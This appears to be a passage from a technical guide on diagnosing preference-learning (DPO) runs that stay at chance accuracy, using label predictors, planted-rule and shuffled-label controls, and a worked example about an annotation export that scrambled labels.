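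A linear classifier can use more of the text. The developer uses an embedding model to turn each response in a pair, together with its prompt, into a vector, and fits a logistic regression to the difference between the two vectors. This is equivalent to training only the scoring head of a reward model. Pukdee and colleagues' linear heads reached 74 to 82 per cent accuracy, so such a classifier can do well on ordinary data.

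With informative features, a few hundred labels may be enough. Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 87 attribute comparisons instead of embeddings. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, accuracy levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. With all the training labels, the regression matched 72.0 per cent of reference labels on average, compared with 66.5 per cent for the language models' own judgments.

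The third predictor is a strong language model that judges each pair in both orders. The developer keeps only the pairs where the judge prefers the same response both times, then counts how many of those verdicts match the labels and how many pairs were dropped. Because the judge needs no training on the dataset, problems with the optimiser can't affect the result, but the choice of judge can. In Cao and colleagues' study, the lowest score, 47.9 per cent, came from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the highest, 72.7 per cent, came from Kimi K3. A developer who had tried only the small model might have concluded that the labels were random.

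| Predictor | If it beats chance | If it stays at chance |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The labels contain a very simple signal | Length may not matter, or its effect may differ between prompts |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | A scoring head could learn something from similar features | The signal may need other features or combinations of features |
| Strong judge, both orders | The labels follow preferences that the judge recognises | The judge may be too weak, or the annotators may have different tastes |

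A predictor may succeed by using features other than quality. Cao and colleagues' regression predicted several judges' labels almost perfectly on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, because clear differences in style made the labels easy to predict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also found verbosity bias in its 2026 judges, so length may predict AI labels without predicting quality. If accuracy drops to 50 per cent when the test is repeated on pairs of nearly equal length, the predictor was probably relying on length. If most chosen responses come from one system, a similar check is to use only pairs in which both responses come from the same system.

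Failure to find a signal is weaker evidence than success, even with a large text model. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, and none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Adding response length, toxicity, signs of a refusal and similarity to the prompt raised the best result to 0.84. All four features can be computed from the text, so the original models had missed information already in their input, although the gain may partly come from shortcuts.

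In the earlier example, where annotators wanted long answers to some prompts and short answers to others, the length rule and a linear classifier without the right combined feature would both score 50 per cent, even though two annotators would agree on 82 per cent of the pairs. When annotators agree this often but the predictors fail, there is reason to try better features or a stronger judge before discarding the data.

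## Training controls that separate bad data from a failed run

Even when annotators agree closely, a particular run may be unable to learn their preference. Developers can test the run by training on data for which they already know what a working setup should do. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least compute. If a full run is one pass over 60,000 pairs, watching the first 20 steps in batches of 64 takes about 2 per cent as much compute, and memorising 32 pairs over 200 passes takes about 11 per cent. Each run on altered labels takes as much as the original.

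### The first few steps

A DPO run should start at a loss of 0.693, and its first real update should lower the loss on the batch it used. This holds even if the labels are random, because the optimiser can follow the gradient from any set of labels. To check this, the developer measures the loss on a batch, updates the model on that batch and measures the loss again. With plain gradient descent, the loss should fall by about the learning rate times the squared gradient norm. In the pair worked through earlier, the gradient norm is 0.05 × 250 = 12.5, so the predicted fall is 0.0002 × 12.5² = 0.031, and the actual fall was 0.0307. AdamW takes steps of a different size, but its first step should still lower the loss.

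If the loss doesn't move, the weights and their gradients help to locate the fault. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, describes a tool that runs 18 checks on a single batch and separates three cases:

- **A weight has no gradient at all.** The model doesn't use it, or something has cut it off from the loss.
- **A weight has a gradient of exactly zero.** This may be intended. In LoRA, matrix B starts at zero, so matrix A has a zero gradient on the first step and should start to change on the second.
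- **A weight has a gradient but doesn't change.** The optimiser is at fault, or rounding has erased the step.

If the weights change but every margin stays at zero, the trained model and the reference probably share weights.

Two other checks take only minutes. The first gradient is proportional to β, as Kruzhilov confirmed, so doubling β should double it. If it doesn't, the setting isn't reaching the loss. A response should also get the same log-probability whether the model scores it alone or in a batch with longer responses. Gwardys found Hugging Face models that ignored their attention mask, the input that marks which tokens are padding.

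Two scores of the same batch can differ slightly because of dropout or rounding, so the developer needs to know how large these differences are when nothing has changed. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to validate training runs. The system compares the gradients from one training step with those from a separate implementation, and reports a fault only if the error is more than four times the measured noise.

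There are two common exceptions. A warm-up may set the first learning rate to exactly zero, so nothing should change until the second step. A run can also pass every check here but move too slowly to learn anything in one epoch.

### Memorising a few pairs

The next test is to train on the same 16 to 64 pairs until the model has memorised them. The pairs should come from different prompts, and the two responses in each pair should still differ clearly after truncation. A large model can fit any labels on so few pairs, so failure to memorise them suggests a fault in the run rather than in the data.

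By default, torchtest2 trains for up to 200 steps, with a target of a tenth of the initial loss. In DPO that target is 0.069, which requires a margin of 2.6, or 26 nats before multiplying by β = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 200 steps can move a weight by only about 0.0002, so a failed test may mean only that training was too short. Repeating the test at ten times the learning rate, without a warm-up, helps rule this out.

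The choice of pairs matters because some sets can't be memorised by any model that gives each response one score:

| Set of 32 pairs | Lowest possible loss | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All from different prompts, with dissimilar responses | Approaches 0 | 100% |
| 8 pairs with identical responses, 24 ordinary pairs | 0.173 | 75% |
| 4 pairs, a copy of each with the opposite label, 24 ordinary pairs | 0.173 | 87.5% |
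| 10 cycles of three responses (30 pairs), 2 ordinary pairs | 0.650 | 69% |

In the last three rows, a good run would seem to fail. Taking only one pair from each prompt avoids the copies and cycles.

A model can in principle memorise near-duplicate pairs with opposite labels, but this may take a very long time. Suppose the gradients of two pairs would have a cosine similarity of 0.99 if their labels matched. With opposite labels, the gradients mostly cancel. Under plain gradient descent, both margins initially grow at 1 per cent of the rate for unrelated pairs. The weights also have to move ten times as far to reach the same margins. A pair whose two responses are nearly identical is also slow to learn, because its gradient is small.

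Passing the test says little about the data, because networks can memorise random labels too. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the classic demonstration. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of pictures in ten classes, and then repeated the training with random labels:

| Network | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
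|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer network | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. The researchers didn't have to change the training settings to fit the random labels. The loss took longer to start falling, but once it did, the networks fitted the labels quickly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes the result as evidence that deep networks are not limited to simple solutions, even in practice. Developers therefore can't rely on a network's preference for simple rules to prevent memorisation.

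The one failure was AlexNet, which could not fit the random labels with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but could without it. If a preference run fails to memorise its pairs, it is worth rerunning it without weight decay and dropout before looking for a bug in the code. Zhang and colleagues also found that networks began to fit images of pure noise sooner than real images with random labels. They suggest this was because the noise images were less alike, which is another reason to choose dissimilar pairs.

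Memorising a few pairs doesn't show that the run is sound either. A model can memorise pairs with swapped columns as easily as correct ones, and a test on 32 short pairs won't detect truncation that removes the responses to long prompts. According to Gwardys, checks on a model before training, including this one, could detect only 3 of 28 real PyTorch bugs collected from Stack Overflow.

### Planting a rule

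A planted-label control keeps the responses but relabels the pairs by a known rule, such as "the shorter response wins". The developer trains as before and measures accuracy on held-out pairs labelled by the same rule. Unlike the memorisation test, this control requires the model to generalise to new pairs. If the model succeeds, the optimiser, the mask and the evaluation work on these prompts and responses, at least well enough for this rule.

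The rule has to depend on the responses, since anything that depends only on the prompt cancels. It should also be about as hard to learn as the real preference. Length is a good first choice because almost any model can learn it, but a model that learns length may still be unable to learn accuracy or tone. For a harder rule, the developer can label the pairs with an existing reward model, as Gao and colleagues did to control the flip rate. If the model being trained learns the length rule but not the reward model's, it may lack the features it needs. If it fails on length after memorising 32 pairs, more likely causes are truncation, too many near-identical responses or too little training.

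The planted labels should enter the pipeline as early as possible. If a conversion script mixes up the chosen and rejected responses, the model will still learn from labels added after that script, and the control won't reveal the fault.

Weakening the rule shows how faint a signal the run can detect. The developer applies it to a share of the pairs, chosen at random, and labels the rest by coin flip. For 60,000 pairs:

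| Share of labels set by the rule | All labels that match the rule | Best possible loss | Roughly equivalent number of clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 60,000 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.562 | 15,000 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.673 | 2,400 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.688 | 600 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 0.692 | 150 |

The held-out pairs should all be labelled by the rule, with no coin flips. A model that has learned a rule planted in 10 per cent of the training labels might then score 80 per cent on them, even though its training loss would be almost the same as chance. If a model learns the rule at 10 per cent but learns nothing from the real labels, any preference in those labels is either weaker than the planted rule or harder to learn. Plumbline's checks use similar logic. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, the system adds that fault to a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it catches the fault.

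Small differences between levels need several random seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF after flipping some of the labels:

| Labels flipped | Reward accuracy, random flips | Reward accuracy, length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Accuracy rose slightly between 10 and 20 per cent random flips, which is probably noise. The control can miss errors that follow a pattern. As the right-hand column shows, a run that tolerates a large share of random flips may still end up near chance accuracy if a small share of the errors is patterned.

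Jia and Wu (2026) also give direct evidence, in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, that DPO can pick up a planted signal. They trained Qwen3 8B on 8,000 multiple-choice prompts in which the text "(Reward: 5)" always stood next to the right answer, then moved the text to a wrong answer. The model scored that wrong answer highest 81 per cent of the time at β = 0.05 and 62 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, it scored option A highest on all 300 test questions, with or without the text, so its top answer couldn't show whether it had learned the signal. Held-out reward accuracy is a safer measure for a planted-label control because it doesn't require the model to change its top answer.

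Jia and Wu also varied how often the planted text marked the right answer, though in supervised training rather than DPO. Models trained on 1,119 science questions followed the text to a wrong answer 95 per cent of the time when it had always been right in training, and 5 per cent of the time when it had been right half the time. A model could learn a similar unintended rule from scores or system names left in real preference data.

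### Shuffling the labels

A shuffled-label control uses the same responses but assigns every label by coip flip, to show what a run looks like when there is nothing to learn. The loss should stay near ln 2 in the first epoch. In later epochs, memorisation should lower the training loss without raising held-out accuracy above about 50 per cent. If the real run looks the same, the model probably learned no more from the real labels than it would from random ones.

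If the shuffled run consistently beats chance on held-out pairs, something is wrong with the experiment. Some original labels may have survived the shuffle, or the held-out set may contain copies of training pairs with the same shuffled labels.

A control run should differ from the real run only in its labels. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) puts shuffled labels through the same pipeline as the real ones, so that both runs get a similar amount of optimisation. For its DPO control, *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) removes identical responses, then pairs two different correct answers to the same problem and picks the winner at random. Every run starts from the same model.

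Assigning labels by coin flip also removes simple patterns, such as a preference for longer responses, that the developer may want to keep in the control. Suppose the longer response wins 60 per cent of the real comparisons. The developer can record each label as "longer" or "shorter" and then shuffle the labels among the pairs. The longer response still wins 60 per cent of the time, but in randomly chosen pairs. A real run that does no better than this control has learned only about length. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses this type of shuffle, which preserves how often each side wins but breaks the link to individual examples.

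A close comparison needs more than one shuffled run. Random labels push the model in a random direction, which may happen to favour longer or more formal responses. Its held-out accuracy could then be 46 or 54 per cent, even with enough test pairs to make sampling error negligible. Repeating the shuffle shows how much the accuracy varies. If the real labels were no better than random, the real run would beat all N shuffled runs with probability 1/(N + 1), so it takes 19 shuffles to reach the 5 per cent level.

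Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used repeated controls in this way in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*. They trained each of two models on each of two sets of human-written answers, giving more weight to the answers that people preferred. For each of the four combinations, they also trained ten controls in which they randomly reassigned the same weights among the answers to each prompt. The real weights improved the margin between preferred and rejected answers on held-out pairs by more than any of the 40 controls did. For a single combination with ten controls, this would happen by chance one time in 11. Chance is much less likely to produce it in all four, although the combinations aren't independent because they share models and data.

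The experiment used weighted maximum likelihood, not DPO, so the size of the gain doesn't transfer to DPO. But the controls also revealed a decline that the preferences hadn't caused. Compared with equal weights, the real weights made the model worse at predicting human answers in general, and so did all 40 random reassignments of those weights. A developer who had run only the real weights might have blamed human preferences for the decline.

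### Comparing a pair in and out of training

Training on shuffled labels shows what memorisation looks like when there is nothing else to learn. Real runs usually combine memorisation with learning, and Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured the two separately in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and left out for the other five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the average probability that models trained on it rank it correctly, minus the same average for models not trained on it.

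Averaged over a dataset, the measure separates three situations:

| Situation | Accuracy on pairs in training | Accuracy on pairs left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that generalises | High | Nearly as high | Small |
| Memorised random labels | Near 100% | About 50% | About 50 points |
| Stall | About 50% | About 50% | About 0 |

The difference alone can't distinguish the first situation from the third, so the developer needs both accuracies.

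Verhoeven and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter model and two datasets of human preferences, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and COMMUNITY (137,000 pairs). The training loss fell sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the models began to see pairs for a second or third time, but held-out accuracy slipped from 65 per cent after one epoch to 63 after three on PRISM, and from 72 to 69 on COMMUNITY. A sudden drop in training loss at an epoch boundary is therefore a sign of memorisation, but it doesn't mean the labels are random, since these models were well above chance on new pairs.

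A pair that the model gets right only after training on it may still be correctly labelled. In PRISM, many such pairs had a very short chosen response. The models had learned that longer responses are usually preferred, so they had to memorise the exceptions. Removing these pairs would strengthen the bias towards length.

The full method is too expensive for most developers. It is also noisy for individual pairs: when only five models were trained without a given pair, the standard error for that pair can be as high as 22 percentage points. Diagnosing a stalled run requires only averages across pairs, so the developer can split the data in half by prompt, train one model on each half and score both models on all the pairs. Each pair is then scored by one model that trained on it and one that didn't.

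Comparing models with each other is less reliable. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks which had memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen images. But preference runs usually start from the same pretrained model, so two runs may agree on unseen pairs for reasons unrelated to the labels. Training two runs on shuffled labels would show how much agreement to expect without any signal.

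### Known data, other learning rates and a larger model

A dataset that has worked before gives a more realistic test than a planted rule. The developer should start with a published recipe, using the same model and settings, and then change one thing at a time until the run fails. Wen and colleagues first run each published recipe unchanged on a small dataset to find any problems before modifying it. They then train for 100 steps on each of three datasets with different formats and lengths. With this and their other checks, they found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of which caused no visible error.

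On human preferences, a successful run may reach an accuracy of only 63 to 72 per cent, as in the HH-RLHF, PRISM and COMMUNITY runs above. If accuracy on the known data also stays at chance, the fault is probably in the run. If training on them succeeds, the code works on those data but may still mishandle the developer's own. For example, the known dataset's prompts might be too short to trigger truncation. To check for this kind of fault, the developer can train on the suspect data with code that someone else has already used successfully.

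Supervised training on the chosen responses tests the formatting with less compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one such run in which the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps. It warns that the loss can also fall when the mask or tokenizer is wrong, so the developer should also read some of the model's answers.

A sweep of learning rates should range from one so low that the margins barely move to one so high that training becomes unstable. If held-out accuracy stays at chance throughout, the learning rate is unlikely to be the cause. Selecting the run with the highest accuracy biases the result upward. With 500 test pairs, the best of five chance-level runs could easily score 52 or 53 per cent, so the selected run needs testing on new pairs.

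The sweep can fail if β is very small. Kruzhilov describes a "dead zone" in which the gradient is too weak from the start for the model to make progress. In one set of runs with plain gradient descent, the zone covered values of β below about 0.0012. The model moved farthest from the reference at a β of roughly 0.003, and less at higher values. Increasing β can therefore help a stalled run, but only up to a point.

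The comparison with a larger model, described earlier, takes the most compute of these controls. If the larger model also stays at chance, the labels are more likely to be the cause.

### From pattern to next test

| Observed pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a batch doesn't fall after an update on it | Disconnected weights, a shared reference, a wrong mask, rounding | Compare the weights and margins before and after the update |
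| First steps are normal, but the model can't memorise 32 dissimilar pairs | Learning rate, rounding, weight decay or dropout | Use fp32 weights, ten times the learning rate and no weight decay or dropout |
| Model memorises the pairs but can't learn a length rule | Truncation, too little training, near-identical responses | Count truncated and duplicate pairs, then train for longer |
| Model learns the length rule but not a reward model's verdicts | Missing features, an unsuitable adapter, a rule that is hard to learn | Try full fine-tuning or a larger model |
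| Model learns planted rules only when they set most of the labels | Too little data, or a run that learns slowly | Add data or raise the learning rate |
| Model learns weak planted rules, but real labels look like shuffled ones | Corrupted labels, near-ties, opposed annotators, cycles, a harder rule | Collect second labels for a few hundred pairs |
| Training loss falls from the second epoch, with held-out accuracy at chance | Memorisation | Compare with a shuffled run |
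| Held-out accuracy is well below 50% | Swapped columns, or test labels that follow different preferences | Read 20 pairs from each set |
| Shuffled runs consistently beat chance on held-out pairs | Leaked labels or repeated pairs | Search for overlap between the two sets |
| A known dataset also stays at chance | Code, settings or software versions | Return to the published recipe and change one thing at a time |

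A run can have more than one fault, so it is worth repeating the failed test after each repair.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a company has 24,000 pairs of customer-support answers that people labelled with the company's own annotation tool. It trains a seven-billion-parameter model on them with DPO for one epoch at β = 0.1. The loss averages 0.695 over the last 100 steps, and the model ranks 497 of 1,000 held-out pairs correctly.

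The first steps look normal, since the weights change and the first update lowers the loss on its own batch. By the end of the epoch, the margins are centred on zero with a typical size of 0.12, or 1.2 nats. If margins of this size were unrelated to the labels, the loss would be about 0.693 + 0.12²/8 = 0.695, which matches the logged loss. Training is changing the model without making it better at predicting the labels.

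It also memorises 32 dissimilar pairs, reaching a loss of 0.02. The company then plants two rules in the training file and measures accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs labelled by the same rule:

| Share of labels set by the rule | Longer response wins | Reward model's choice wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 78% |
| 50% | 94% | 72% |
| 20% | 82% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 52% |
| 5% | 53% | 51% |

With a margin of error of about 3 points, the run can detect the length rule in 10 per cent of the labels and the harder rule in 20 per cent. Five runs trained on shuffled labels score between 46.8 and 52.9 per cent on the real held-out labels, a range that includes the original score of 49.7 per cent. A run on a known dataset scores 67 per cent. On the company's own labels, runs with four other learning rates and a run with a larger model all score between 48 and 52 per cent.

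The run works, so the company checks the labels. Two new annotators independently label 300 of the training pairs. They agree with each other on 76 per cent of the pairs, but each agrees with the original labels on only 51 per cent. People who read these answers seem to share a preference that the original labels don't reflect.

If the file's labels had started out like the new ones and a fraction e had then been flipped at random, the new labels would agree with the file at a rate of 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × 0.26. The measured agreement is 51 per cent, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points, which would put e between about 37 and 59 per cent. A fault that scrambled every label would give 50 per cent agreement, which is within that margin. The result could also mean that the original annotators had different tastes from the new ones, or that they labelled at random.

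To check for a fault, an employee enters 200 comparisons into the annotation tool and always picks the longer response. The exported file lists the longer response as chosen in only 104 of them. The tool shows each pair in random order, and its export script ignores that order. The company's planted labels hadn't revealed the fault because they were added to the training file after the export.

The export most likely scrambled the labels. But the test proves only that the current version of the script is faulty, and an earlier version may have exported some of the 24,000 pairs correctly. If the tool saved the display orders, the company can use them to rebuild the labels. Otherwise it needs new labels.

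Nobody yet knows whether the model can learn the repaired labels. The harder planted rule was detectable when it set 20 per cent of the labels, roughly equivalent to 960 clean pairs. About 3,000 new labels, with the annotators' usual disagreement, should therefore lift accuracy above chance if the real preference is no harder to learn than the reward model's. If accuracy stays near 50 per cent, the scrambled export wasn't the only problem.
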